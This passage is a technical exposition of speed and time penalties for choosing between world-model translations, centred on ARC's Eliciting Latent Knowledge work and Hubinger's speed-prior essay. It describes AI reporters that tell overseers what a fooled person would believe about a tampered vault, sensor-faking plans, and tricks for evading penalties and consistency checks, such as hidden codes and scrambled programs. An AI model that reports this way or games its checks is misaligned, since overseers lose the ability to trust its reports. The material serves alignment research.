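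A machine could also have a built-in instruction for the kind of inference P performs. If this reduced P's running time to 2¹⁰ steps, P would be shorter and faster than D, and D would lose at every λ. So whether the intended bridge is the fast one depends on which operations count as a single step. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, discusses a common Bayesian view that inductive inference has only a relative justification, and that in this sense there is no universal prior. A machine and an exchange rate together determine a prior over bridges, and neither observation nor mathematics determines which pair is correct.

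### Choosing the exchange rate

Hubinger raises this problem in *Musings on the Speed Prior*. People often argue for speed priors by claiming that some balance between speed and simplicity would favour the right model, which he finds "hardly comforting" if nobody knows how to find that balance. He thinks the best option is to use circuit size, which has no parameter for adjusting the balance, but he sees no clear reason why the balance it strikes would be the right one. In the diamond example, circuit size strikes the wrong balance, at least with 10,000 records, because it selects Q.

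Setting λ = 1 also avoids a choice, but it makes the result depend on the unit of time. If we measured time in blocks of 1,000 steps and added one bit per block, λ would be 0.001 bits per step, and D would win instead of Q.

Another approach is to treat λ as a belief about how long the intended bridge takes to run. A score of |p| + λt corresponds to a prior weight of 2^−(|p| + λt), so each extra step multiplies the weight by 2^−λ. If running time were independent of length, its average under this prior would be about 1.44/λ steps for small λ. That average is about 1.9 million steps at the lower end of D's range and about 4 at the upper end. Someone who expected the intended bridge to take a few thousand steps would set λ well inside the range. This approach makes λ easier to discuss, but it requires evidence about how much computation intended translations usually need.

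We could look for that evidence in cases where people already agree on the right translation. Each case gives a range of λ in which the agreed translation wins, and we could choose a value that lies in all the ranges. For example, if one case required λ to be between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁴ and another between 10⁻⁶ and 0.1, we could choose 10⁻⁵. If no value lies in all the ranges, a single linear penalty on time can't account for the agreed translations.

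A value of λ that works in small cases may also fail in larger ones. If the new model described the room in so much detail that every program took 1,000 times as long, D's range would move to between 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 0.00042. An agent with λ = 0.001 would then switch from D to Q, even though the goal and the programs' lengths had not changed. One remedy is to divide each running time by the new model's running time, so that λ is a penalty per run of the model, but the ranking then depends on how efficiently someone has programmed the model.

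A hard time limit per state is often easier to justify than an exchange rate, because it can be based on the agent's hardware and the number of plans it has to compare. Any limit from 4,096 steps to just under 2³⁰ selects D, since Q is longer and P takes too long. But a limit based on hardware rises as computers get faster. An agent with a limit of 2²⁰ steps uses D. If its computer became 1,024 times as fast, its limit would rise to 2³⁰ steps and it would switch to P, which is shorter, so a hardware upgrade would change its goal.

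### Averaging over bridges

An agent could avoid choosing a single winner by averaging the translated utilities, with more weight on bridges that have better scores. In de Blanc's framework, the average is itself a stochastic bridge. If bridge i has weight wᵢ, the combined bridge sends state s to old state r with probability

φ(r | s) = Σᵢ wᵢ · φᵢ(r | s).

If the weights are 2^(−score), averaging rarely changes anything. Under Kt, P's score is 782 bits lower than D's, so P gets 2⁷⁸² times as much weight. With a linear charge, one bridge has more than 1,000 times the weight of the other unless λ is within about 1.3% of the threshold.

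Near the threshold, the agent's choice also depends on how much is at stake. Leaving Q aside, let w be D's weight. The guard is worth 0.90 under both bridges, and the photograph is worth 0.99 − 0.49w. The guard is therefore better once w exceeds about 0.18, because the photograph is only slightly better than the guard under P but much worse under D. An agent that used only the winning bridge would hang the photograph until w reached one half.

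Cohen and colleagues' agent pursues reward by planning with the single most probable world model. It uses a mixture of models only to decide when to let a human mentor take over. This suits their theorem, which guarantees that the most probable model will eventually be benign. If the agent planned with a mixture, the other models would keep some weight, and a plan that looked extremely good under one of them could still be chosen.

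Averaging has more effect if the agent is uncertain about λ. Suppose it considers every value from 10⁻⁹ to 10 and gives each factor of ten the same probability. P then wins with probability 29%, D with 57% and Q with 14%. With these probabilities as weights, the guard is worth 0.78, locking the door 0.66 and the photograph 0.57, so the agent posts a guard even though it doesn't know the right λ. The result doesn't depend much on the ends of the range. The photograph would be better than the guard only if the range started below about 10⁻³², and locking the door would be better only if the range extended above about 160.

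This works partly because the utilities lie between 0 and 1, which limits how much any bridge can contribute. Suppose instead that the agent wants as many diamonds in the room as possible. It can bring in 10 real ones or make the sensors report a million. Even if P has a weight of only 0.1%, the false readings contribute 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 to the average, so the agent prefers them to the real diamonds. With a goal like this, giving an unwanted bridge a small weight isn't enough, because the agent can look for plans that make the bridge's errors larger.

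## Does a time penalty favour reading the facts over simulating a person?

In the diamond example, bridge P inferred the diamond's location from sensor readings, and bridge D read it from the new model's own representation of the room. P was shorter and D was faster only because we chose numbers that made them so. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask which kind of bridge would be shorter or faster if both models came from machine learning. They wrote for the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep advanced AI systems honest and safe.

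*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault by operating many sensors and motors. A learned model, the predictor, takes recent camera video and a proposed series of actions and forecasts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose forecast looks good to people. Some of these actions stop a thief, but others replace the diamond with a fake or put a picture in front of the camera. To forecast the video correctly in those cases, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state. A second model, the reporter, reads this internal state and answers questions, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

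The reporter translates from the predictor's model of the world to the one people use. It is trained on situations simple enough for people to be sure what happened.

### Two reporters with the same training answers

Christiano and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that both the predictor and the people reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a network of variables, with arrows pointing to each variable from the ones its probabilities depend on. Inference means fixing the observed variables and working out the probabilities of the others. This can take an enormous amount of computation because it requires finding the best explanations for the observations.

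One possible reporter, the direct translator, computes each variable in the human net from variables in the predictor's net. For example, the human net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with the values "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might instead have a separate variable for what is at each point in space. The direct translator searches these points for the diamond and reports which of the three places it is in.

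The other reporter, the human simulator, takes only the actions and the video from the predictor. It does inference in the human net and reports what a person would conclude from that video.

Both reporters give the right answer whenever people can tell what happened, so they fit the training examples equally well. If the people labelling the examples make mistakes, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces them. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such errors aside, since the problem is hard even without them. The reporters disagree once the tampering is good enough to fool people. The direct translator then reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe, which leaves the system with the same incentive to fool the camera as before.

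De Blanc's method would choose the wrong translation. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a world that is in state X but has been tampered with to look like state Y. By de Blanc's measure, the fit is best when the translation maps X to Y, because this reproduces what the human model predicts. The intended translation would map X to a state that differs from Y but produces the same sensor readings.

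Better training examples can rule out some reporters that simulate a person, but not all of them. For example, a person could do the tampering and then label the result. Suppose people could think of 100 flaws in the camera's software and the person exploits flaw 9. A reporter that simulates an observer who thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 would give the wrong answer. But a reporter that does better inference in the same human net could check all 100 flaws and answer correctly. If AI assistants improve people's understanding of the world, a reporter can simulate people with that better understanding.

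The direct translator's real competitor is therefore a simulator that does the best inference it can in the best model people could understand. This simulator fails only when the tampering depends on something missing from that model, such as an unfamiliar fact about transistors. No label can distinguish the two reporters in such cases, so the choice between them has to depend on how they compute their answers.

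### Why a length penalty can fail

A length penalty may favour a direct translator over a human simulator when the predictor is small. The simulator has to contain the whole human model even if it answers only one question, whereas the translator needs only the definitions of the concepts in that question.

But the simulator's length depends only on the human model, while the translator's also depends on the predictor. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that represents the world in terms of low-level physics. To count the people in a room, a translator has to define atoms in terms of fields, molecules in terms of atoms, rigid bodies in terms of molecules, and people in terms of rigid bodies. They see no obvious limit on how long these definitions could become as the predictor grows, so the simulator could eventually be shorter than the translator.

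A worked example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The predictor keeps track of every cell. The people in this world see only the total number of live cells in large blocks, and they explain these totals with a few kinds of objects: one stays still, another flickers and a third moves diagonally. The direct translator stores the exact pattern of cells for each kind of object and looks for it in the predictor's grid. The human simulator stores the rules by which objects move and change, and looks for a history of objects that would produce the observed totals.

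If each object consisted of 1,000 times as many cells, the stored patterns would be about 1,000 times as long. The rules for how objects behave would grow by a smaller factor, because people would still describe the objects in the same broad terms. The human simulator is therefore shorter when the objects are large enough, so a length penalty can favour the wrong reporter. This example doesn't show how often real predictors would be like this.

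### Reusing the predictor's inference

A time penalty seems more promising, because the simulator has to do inference in the human net while the translator only looks up the answer. The same objection applies at first, because if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, the translator may need to read a great many of them to answer almost any question. In the Game of Life, for example, it has to match every cell in a pattern. Christiano and colleagues assume that people's observations become coarser as the objects get larger, so the simulator's time grows more slowly than the translator's.

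If the simulator always took the same amount of time, a large enough predictor would make the translator slower than the simulator. But the simulator is supposed to do the best inference it can, and harder inference takes longer. The translator can reuse the inference the predictor did to forecast the video, while the simulator has to start again from the video. Since a larger predictor can solve harder inference problems, the translator may save more time as the predictor grows.

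Reuse can also shorten the translator's program, but at most by the length of the human model's description, which is fixed if there is a limit to what people can come to understand. The time saved can be as large as all the computation spent on inference in that model, and that amount can grow as computers become more powerful. A time penalty might therefore work in cases where a length penalty fails.

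Whether a time penalty favours the translator over the simulator depends on how hard the training questions are. If they need only easy inference in the human model, the simulator can answer them in a time that doesn't grow with the size of the predictor. Suppose the translator reads 10¹⁰ of the predictor's 10¹³ variables for each question, at one step per variable. The simulator takes 10⁹ steps on an easy question, a tenth of the translator's time, and 10¹² on a hard one. The translator then has the lower average time only if more than about 0.9% of the training questions are hard.

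A hard question is useful only if the predictor has already solved the problem and people know the answer in some other way. A person who did the tampering might know it, for instance. Christiano and colleagues give an encrypted message as an example that may not help. Deciphering it could take too much computation for the predictor as well as the simulator, so neither reporter could answer and the question would favour neither.

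Christiano and colleagues don't rule out a training set with enough questions of this kind. They consider this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier ones, and leave the search for such a training set to further research. They also don't need direct translation to be the best strategy by itself. It would be enough if the fastest reporter had to contain a direct translator alongside some shortcuts, because we might be able to extract the translator and discard the shortcuts. Since nobody would know the shortcuts in advance, they suggest imitative generalization, a speculative method that searches for information people could use to do the reporter's task themselves. They think it plausible, but less than 50% likely, that better penalties would force most bad reporters to use direct translation internally.

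### Counting the predictor's time too

So far the time penalty has counted only the reporter's own computation. Christiano and colleagues also consider adding the time the predictor took to compute whatever the reporter reads. The human simulator reads the predicted video, which the predictor computes last, so its penalty would include the time for the whole forecast. The direct translator's penalty would include only the time until the predictor had computed the diamond's location.

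For example, suppose a robber puts a fake picture in front of the camera, steals the diamond and leaves, and the picture later rips. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. The simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed the rip, because a person watching the video would notice something wrong only when the picture rips.

A time penalty does not favour reading the facts when the predictor can work out what people will believe before it works out what is true. Suppose a robber first tampers undetectably with the camera and decides later whether to take the diamond, and the predictor takes 10⁹ steps to reach the tampering and 5 × 10⁹ to reach the theft. A reporter could stop as soon as it can show that either the diamond will be safe or people will believe it is safe. It would then answer "safe" after 10⁹ steps, while an honest reporter would need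 five times as long.

The rule makes no errors on training examples where people's beliefs are correct. If it saves time on any of those examples, the penalty favours a reporter that uses it.

### Consistency checks

Comparing the human simulator's answers across many situations is another way to make it slower. Its answers are each convincing alone but need not be consistent with one another. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which such answers form a suspicious pattern.

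A robber will take the diamond unless the vault's system stops the robbery. Some of the system's plans include an innocent-looking feature X, such as reading one location in the computer's memory over and over. This can corrupt nearby memory and help disable the camera, but people don't know that. Given X, the predictor assigns a probability of 49% to tampering and 1% to a successful defence, while people assign 1% to each. The diamond looks safe if either happens, so the predictor assigns a probability of about 50% to the diamond looking safe, while people assign about 2%.

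The human simulator takes the 50% from the predictor but explains it as a person would. When the diamond looks safe, it considers tampering and a successful defence equally likely, and almost never reports both:

| Given X | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 25% | 49% |
| Successful defence | 25% | 1% |
| Both | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| Both, if the two were independent | 6% | 0.5% |

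(Christiano and colleagues give 0.5% for both under the human simulator, but their method of calculation gives half that.)

In the simulator's answers, tampering and defence occur together far less often than they would by chance. The translator's answers show no such pattern, so a penalty on correlations like this would favour the translator in this case.

To avoid the penalty, a simulator would have to consider how its answer fits with its answers to other inputs, without knowing which inputs the check will use. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result in complexity theory. A verifier with little computing power can check many more claims by questioning two cooperating provers who can't communicate during the questioning than by questioning one. The two provers have to agree in advance on a story that works for every combination of questions, which can take more than exponential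 time if the story is false. Similarly, if there are enough possible checks, telling the truth might be the fastest way to pass them all.

Christiano and colleagues doubt that this would always work. They suspect that for any set of checks, some false set of answers would pass, since otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. A reporter could start with the simulator's probabilities, look for correlations that the checks would penalize, and shift the probabilities to offset them. This reporter would even look more consistent than the direct translator, because honest answers reveal errors in the human model.

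The reporter must locate the human model's errors to shift the probabilities in the right direction. This seems to require running the full predictor on several inputs, which would be slow, but an intermediate model might reveal the same errors. In one of Christiano and colleagues' examples, the human net has size N, the intermediate model 2N and the predictor 10¹²N. If computation is proportional to size, a million runs of the intermediate model take less time than reading one in every thousand of the predictor's variables. Christiano and colleagues say that their argument is far from conclusive and that some consistency check may still give the translator a large advantage.

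A simulator could also give people's answers where people are sure, and invent a consistent world for everything else. The invented world only has to pass the consistency checks, so it can be much simpler than the real one. Building it still takes some computation, so the checks make the simulator somewhat slower, though not necessarily slower than the translator.

### Competing with every other reporter

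Even if the translator were faster than the simulator, a time penalty might favour a third reporter. Hubinger raises this objection in *Musings on the Speed Prior*, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge it. The penalty would favour direct translation only if translating saved more time or error per extra bit of program than any other change to the reporter.

Suppose three reporters fit all the training answers:

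| Reporter | Length, in bits | Steps per question |
|---|---|---|
| Plain human simulator | 10 million | 10¹² |
| Human simulator with shortcuts | 11 million | 10¹¹ |
| Direct translator | 30 million | 10¹⁰ |

Against the plain simulator alone, the translator wins if the exchange rate λ is above about 2 × 10⁻⁵ bits per step. The simulator with shortcuts raises this threshold to about 2 × 10⁻⁴, because it saves most of the time with only a million extra bits. If better shortcuts brought the simulator below 10¹⁰ steps while keeping it shorter than 30 million bits, the translator would lose at every exchange rate. To show that a time penalty favours the translator, one therefore has to show both that inference in the human model is hard and that no approximation with a lower total penalty than the translator gives the same training answers.

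A time penalty needs a simplicity component to keep it from favouring memorised answers, but that component again favours the simulator if the direct translator is much longer. Hubinger thinks this is the main reason the argument for the translator fails. He says he has found many extra terms that help the translator more than the simulator, but none that works without a simplicity term. None of them is a full solution in the worst case, where the translator can be arbitrarily longer than the simulator.

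He is less negative overall. He thinks giving more weight to speed would probably make AI systems safer, though there is a reasonable chance it would also make them perform worse.

### The circuit distillation prior

Christiano and colleagues considered a different kind of penalty, on reporters that work with many predictors. The direct translator works with only one. For example, it might detect a diamond by checking whether the 38th and 187th variables in the predictor are equal, and its answers would be nonsense with a predictor that arranged the variables differently. The human simulator needs only the video and the actions, so it works with almost any predictor.

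They also found a way around this penalty. A simulator could memorise what the predictor should look like, check a few random places before answering, and give nonsense if anything is different. It would then work with only one predictor. This takes little extra computation, and few extra bits if the predictor has a short description. A model of physics can have a short description despite its huge number of variables, because every atom follows the same laws. An even simpler trick is to memorise only the predictor's size and give nonsense for any smaller predictor. This defeats a version of the penalty based on the smallest predictor the reporter works with.

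The circuit distillation prior, a proposal from 2022, tries to repair this penalty. It combines the reporter's circuit size with a measure of how much the reporter reveals about the predictor. Let M be the predictor, f a reporter that passes the consistency checks, and c the circuit size, with one bit for each gate. The score is

c*(f) = c(f) + the bits needed to specify M, given that f gives the right training answers with M.

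A reporter that depends on many details of M gets a lower score, because knowing that it works already narrows down what M could be. If M_f is the smallest predictor with which f gives the right training answers, the score is approximately

c*(f) ≈ c(f) + c(M) − c(M_f).

The direct translator does very little reasoning, so the predictor has to contain all the answers in the form the translator takes as input. M_f should then be the whole of M, and the translator's score is c(direct).

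The human simulator uses much less of M. A predictor that forecasts what people do already contains a model of people, which the simulator can borrow instead of storing its own. If H is this part of M, a predictor consisting only of H is enough for the simulator. Its score is

c(simulator) + c(M) − c(H).

Size alone favours the direct translator only if c(direct) < c(simulator). The new prior requires only

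c(direct) < c(simulator) + c(M) − c(H),

where the last two terms give the size of the predictor's non-human part.

For example, suppose M has 1,000,000 gates, of which 100,000 model people. The simulator has 400,000 gates and the translator has 1,200,000. Size alone favours the simulator. Under the circuit distillation prior, the simulator's score also includes the 900,000 gates of M that don't model people, for a total of 1,300,000. The prior therefore favours the translator, even though the translator is three times as large as the simulator. If the translator had 1,400,000 gates, the prior would favour the simulator.

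Memorising the predictor's size no longer helps the simulator, because so many predictors have a million gates that knowing the number barely narrows them down. (The approximate formula doesn't capture this, because it depends only on the smallest predictor that works. One remedy is to add random gates to smaller predictors until they are as large as M.) Checking individual gates doesn't help either, because each check adds at least one gate to the simulator and saves at most one in specifying M.

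The simulator would benefit from a test, in the form of a small circuit, that could recognise M without looking at most of its gates. The translator's advantage would then shrink from the size of the predictor's non-human part to the size of the test. If the predictor is the simplest model that fits the data, the test can't have a shorter description than the part it recognises, since otherwise "the smallest circuit that passes this test" would describe that part more briefly. Such a test is therefore unlikely, though possible, because it would have to be a smaller circuit than that part without having a shorter description.

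The main weakness is that the translator may be much larger than the predictor. The extra term can't exceed the size of the predictor's non-human part, so it can't compensate for an arbitrarily large translator. A circuit penalty at least makes a tiny predictor less likely than a length penalty does, because a model of physics needs a separate set of gates for each atom even if one short law describes them all. The prior also has the problem that a penalty of one bit per gate doesn't give a probability distribution over circuits of all sizes. A penalty per gate that grows with the logarithm of the circuit's size would avoid this but could change the comparison.

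### How complex can translation be?

Both the time penalty and the distillation prior would be easier to defend if the translator couldn't be much more complex than the predictor, and there is some reason to hope for this. If we say the predictor knows a fact only when it uses that fact to make better forecasts, the fact must play a role in the predictor's computation. The translator's complexity might then need to exceed that of the relevant part of the predictor by at most h, an amount that depends only on the human model.

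If this holds for circuit size, c(direct) is at most c(M) + h. The direct translator then wins under the distillation prior whenever

c(H) + h < c(simulator).

The size of the predictor's non-human part cancels out, so making the predictor larger would no longer help the simulator. But nobody has proved the limit on the translator, and h could be larger than the simulator.

The answer also depends on what we mean by knowledge. Defining it as everything that anyone could infer from the predictor's computation would require too much of the translator. A predictor that represents how a row of dominoes is arranged would count as knowing how each one falls, even if it never calculates this, so the translator would have to work out the falls itself.

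Under a narrower definition, the predictor knows a fact if a program with a Levin score below some limit L can read the fact from a record of the predictor's computation. Someone with a readable book about an algorithm therefore knows the algorithm, while someone with an encrypted copy doesn't. The program may return "unknown". Otherwise, a single situation in which the predictor lacked the information would disqualify the program.

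This definition can count too much as knowledge, such as the output of a program that recognises just one situation and prints a stored answer for it. That wouldn't make the reporter less safe, since the reporter would only reveal more than the predictor really knows. The definition also requires perfect answers, which is a more serious problem because it excludes a program that is right 95% of the time.

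A low limit L guarantees that a short and reasonably fast translator exists, but finding it may still take too long. Levin's search could take about 2ᴸ steps even with a reliable test for the right translator, and the training examples don't provide such a test. A still narrower definition would count only facts that the predictor represents itself as knowing. That definition might make the translator easier to find, but it is harder to state formally and would give weaker protection.

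### The 2022 prize

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ways of training an honest reporter. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, totalling $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*.

Many of the counterexamples assume that the human simulator is both simpler and faster than the direct translator. If so, a small change to the simulator can usually defeat a new penalty and still leave it simpler and faster. Some proposals rewarded reporters whose answers vary when the video stays the same, since the translator can distinguish a real diamond from a convincing fake. But a simulator could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers and choose among the explanations that a person would consider possible. Other proposals relied on detecting a model of people inside the reporter, which a simulator could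 hide by scrambling its program. These counterexamples show that the proposals fail in the worst case, but they assume that the simulator is faster, so they aren't evidence that it is faster in practice.

A few proposals might make the simulator do more computation. One would train another AI system to use the reporter's answers, and reward the reporter if they were useful. A simulator could cheat by using its wording, or its answers to questions that people can't settle, as a code. Limiting the possible answers and requiring them to be consistent could make such a code much harder to compute. The Alignment Research Center replied that some facts might still be free to vary, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon, but acknowledged that this was an additional pessimistic assumption.

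Another proposal would compress the predictor's state so that it still answers many questions but no longer reveals what the camera shows. In principle, the best compression would use the human simulator to identify which worlds a person considers likely and give those worlds the shortest codes. The simplest way to do this requires listing every possible world. The Center was unsure whether any practical method could approximate this, but thought that requiring compression did make a bad reporter's job harder. It expected the best compression to use direct translation in some places and human simulation in others.

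A third proposal makes translation directly useful to the predictor. Partway through its forecast, the predictor would describe the situation in human terms, and a separate system would do further inference in the human model and return the result. A predictor that simulated a person to produce the description would already have done that inference, so it would save nothing. An honest description could save computation. But the predictor might save even more by describing a fictional world that contains an important computer running whatever calculation the predictor needs. The separate system would then carry out that calculation, using a description that had almost nothing to do with the real vault.

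Others suggested starting with a small predictor and enlarging it gradually. Direct translation might be the simplest or fastest reporter for the small predictor, and at each later stage, adjusting the translator might be easier than replacing it with a simulator. The Center objects that a predictor can develop a completely new way of forecasting alongside the old one. The translator would then need a new part, and a simulator could be easier to add than more direct translation.

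The Center also considered whether simulating people with AI assistants might be too slow or complex to compete with direct translation. It said that showing this would take a new argument, and that the extra complexity would have to matter for predicting the training answers. None of these proposals supplied training questions or checks that would force the simulator to do more work than the translator, which the time penalty had also lacked in 2021.

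### After the prize

The Alignment Research Center's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, turns to the reasons behind a model's predictions. It looks for a way to distinguish predictions in which the diamond really stays in the vault from predictions in which someone tampers with the cameras. This develops a 2021 suggestion by Christiano and colleagues that a translator's answers are consistent because they follow the predictor's structure, while a simulator's are consistent because it searches for a consistent story. They hoped that preferring the simpler of these explanations would work as a better version of the time penalty.

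*A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, a summary of the Alignment Research Center's work, says that ARC has moved away from the approaches in the 2021 report. ARC has since said that the most promising approach to its broader agenda is to find formal explanations of how neural networks produce their behaviour. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director plans to concentrate on finding these explanations and using them to detect and correct misalignment. One ARC researcher wrote that its theoretical work progressed faster in 2025 than at any time since 2022. This work includes methods that estimate a quantity from the structure of a calculation about as efficiently as random sampling does.

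The older debate was still live in February 2025, when the funder Open Philanthropy linked to *Musings on the Speed Prior* in a list of technical safety research it wanted to support. But a time penalty would favour reading the facts if the training questions required inference that the predictor had already done, the simulator couldn't approximate that inference with less computation, and the translator's extra length didn't outweigh the time it saved. Christiano and colleagues did not establish any of these conditions, and their counterexamples show only that each could fail.

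"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" suggests a more modest use for the penalty. For protecting the vault with little time to prepare, it proposes training many reporters with different combinations of penalties on length, on time and on working with many different predictors, and rejecting any plan if even one reporter warns of tampering. A time penalty would then be useful if it produced just one reporter that noticed the theft, even if it selected human simulators elsewhere.

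## Are the meanings people intend cheap to compute?

A time penalty can select the intended translation only if that translation takes less computation than the wrong ones that fit the same records. One reason to expect that it does is that people apply most of their concepts quickly. Someone glancing at a table can recognize a cup on it within half a second. If a neuron takes about five milliseconds to respond, at most about 100 neurons can act one after another in that time, although billions can act at the same time.

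In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger argues from the fact that the brain, compared with a computer, has a huge amount of memory close at hand but performs serial steps very slowly. The brain can therefore store another fact easily, but it needs a lot of time for another long chain of steps. If we think of the brain's design as a prior over the algorithms a person can learn, that prior strongly favors fast algorithms. People learned their concepts under this prior, so a bridge to those concepts might need few serial steps, though perhaps a long program.

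Hubinger doubts that we should like the brain's prior once we separate it from the hard-coded parts of the brain that produce human values. He is more persuaded by the argument that brains can solve complex tasks, so a prior weighted towards speed might too. But it is unclear how much of the brain's success comes from that weighting.

The argument also supports a penalty on depth more than one on total computation, because billions of neurons working for half a second perform a great deal of computation. People quickly judge what is happening from their senses, and the human simulator has the same task. If a brain can get from a camera image to "the diamond is in the vault" in 100 serial steps, a program that imitates the brain may also be fast. Christiano and colleagues' hope for a time penalty depended on that inference being slow.

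### Quick use and reflection

Many quick judgements rely on cues, as bridge Q did when it checked the door instead of the diamond. People recognise gold by its colour and weight. A buyer could therefore mistake a gold-plated tungsten bar for gold, since tungsten is almost exactly as dense. After cutting the bar open, the buyer would say that it had never been a gold bar. The intended translation is the one people would endorse if they understood both models, so it has to match the buyer's second judgement. The speed of the first judgement doesn't show how much computation the second one takes.

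How much computation an intended meaning takes depends on whether reflection on it ends in a short rule. Chemists took centuries to find out what gold is, but the result is a short test for nuclei with 79 protons. A translation between world models can include that test without repeating the research. Other considered judgements may not reduce to a short test. What a patient would say about an operation after an hour's thought may depend on so much of her history that the only way to find out is to simulate the hour, in which case her answer would be logically deep.

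Suppose that simulating her takes 10¹⁵ steps for each second of thought. A half-second reaction then takes 5 × 10¹⁴ steps, and an hour's reflection takes 3.6 × 10¹⁸, which is 7,200 times as many. Under Levin complexity, the hour adds only about 13 bits more than the half-second. Under a linear penalty of 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ bits per step, the lowest rate at which bridge D beat bridge P in the diamond example, the hour adds about 2.7 trillion bits. So a penalty just large enough to rule out the sensor-based bridge would also rule out any bridge that simulated an hour's reflection for each state, if a quicker one fitted the same records.

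A person may not even have a single considered judgement to compute. Mindermann and Armstrong cite experiments on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer. In other studies, question order changed how people assessed their own values. Philosophers have proposed reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two agree, but Mindermann and Armstrong call proposals of this kind underdefined and disputed. Computing what a person "would endorse" has no definite running time until someone specifies which arguments she hears, in what order, and when she stops.

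### Bouncing spheres

In Hubinger's example of bouncing spheres, a speed prior can select a cue even though a short general rule exists. Suppose testing a pair for a collision takes 20 steps. The general program tests all 4,950 pairs, which takes 99,000 steps for each simulated moment. A program that tests only the 300 original pairs of neighbours takes 6,000 steps, but is perhaps 100 bits longer because it has to specify those pairs.

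While the spheres stay near their starting positions, both programs predict perfectly. The general program has the lower Levin complexity, because the neighbours-only program saves only 4 bits by testing fewer pairs. With a linear penalty of λ bits per step, the neighbours-only program scores better if λ is above 100/93,000, or about 0.0011.

Once the spheres have mixed thoroughly, a pair about to collide is no more likely than any other pair to be on the old list. The list contains 6% of all pairs, so the program misses about 94% of collisions and predicts that those spheres will pass through each other. Hubinger gives loop inlining as another such shortcut. A program can save time by replacing a loop with a fixed number of copies of its body, but it fails when a case needs more repetitions than any case in training.

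More varied training data can reverse the result. If each missed collision adds a 30-bit exception to the neighbours-only program, the general program scores better after 28 exceptions at λ = 0.01 and after about 3,100 at λ = 1. These figures ignore the time needed to look up the exceptions.

A third program could sort the spheres into small boxes at each moment and test only pairs in the same or adjacent boxes. Suppose it is 300 bits longer than the general program and takes 15,000 steps. Before mixing, it loses to the fixed list of neighbours, which is both shorter and faster. Once enough exceptions have ruled out the list, the third program beats the general program for any λ above about 0.0036. It is fast and still correct after mixing, so a time penalty can favour a program that generalises well if the data have already excluded faster shortcuts.

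Anyone who keeps watching the spheres will get those data, because they will see the collisions the model missed. A bridge can be corrected this way only if someone knows the right translation in the unusual cases and records it.

### Temperature and wellbeing

Applying a concept in the old model and finding it in the new one are separate computations, and either can take many steps. The old model of a gas might have a variable for its temperature, which takes one step to read. If the new model contains 10²⁰ separate atoms, the bridge has to compute the temperature from their motions. For a gas of single atoms, temperature is proportional to average kinetic energy. Averaging over all the atoms would take more than 10²⁰ steps, but a random sample of 10,000 usually gives the answer to within about 1%.

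A bridge could use even less computation by always reading the same 10,000 places in one corner. This works while the gas is at equilibrium, but if someone lights a fire at the other end of the room, the corner becomes a misleading cue, like the fixed list of neighbours.

A broader definition of temperature, which also covers magnets and radiation, defines it by how fast entropy rises with energy. Entropy is the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements with a given energy. If a bridge counted the arrangements one by one, each additional two-state atom would double the work. Physicists have formulas that avoid the count for many materials, but each formula makes the bridge longer.

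The new model can also make an intended meaning faster to compute than its cue. If the model stores the number of protons in each nucleus, a bridge can check for gold by reading those numbers. A bridge that used colour instead would have to compute how the electrons reflect light, unless the model had already done so. A time penalty would then favour the bridge that people would endorse, even though people find colour much easier to check.

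Wellbeing is harder to compute in both models. A person can judge a friend's mood from a smile, but few people would say that a forced smile makes someone's life go well. Suppose the old model already describes the friend's memories, plans and feelings, and the utility function U works out her wellbeing from them by a long calculation. The same U runs after every bridge, so under a linear time penalty it adds roughly the same amount to each candidate's penalty and leaves their ranking unchanged. The intended bridge is at a disadvantage only because it has to find memories, plans and feelings among the new model's neurons. But if the old model has just one variable called "wellbeing", the bridge has to do the whole calculation, and a bridge that looks for smiles is faster by a much larger margin.

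The brain may already do some of this computation. A feeling such as pain has to affect behaviour within a fraction of a second, so the brain must represent it in a form that other parts of the brain can use quickly, and a bridge could perhaps read the same representation. But people can act without calculating how well their whole lives have gone, so the answer to that may not already be computed anywhere.

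### Is physics cheap to compute?

A time penalty would be easier to defend if the whole world were quick to compute. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, follows the computer pioneer Konrad Zuse in assuming that a machine computes the universe deterministically. He gives slow computations little probability because he finds it plausible that such a machine has limited resources. He objects to Solomonoff's prior because it gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. In *Speed Prior*, a Serious Science lecture, he compares the universe to a personal computer, which produces most of its data within microseconds and very little of it over several days.

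His assumption has unusual consequences. The probability that the universe will last 2ⁿ times as long as it already has is at most 2⁻ⁿ, so its chance of lasting another 14 trillion years is less than 1 in 1,000. Apparently random events such as radioactive decay must come from an undiscovered fast pseudorandom generator. Large-scale quantum computing will not work well, because it would need exponentially growing resources. In the lecture he allows that machines for simulating quantum systems may work, but not universal quantum computers that could break cryptographic codes.

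Hubinger uses quantum mechanics as evidence against a speed prior. The central formula of the standard model of particle physics fits on one page, but quantum systems are notoriously hard to simulate. The obvious method stores a separate number for every combination of the particles' states, so 1,000 two-state particles need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ numbers. Physicists know many approximations that give essentially the same results much faster, but Hubinger sees no evidence that the universe works that way.

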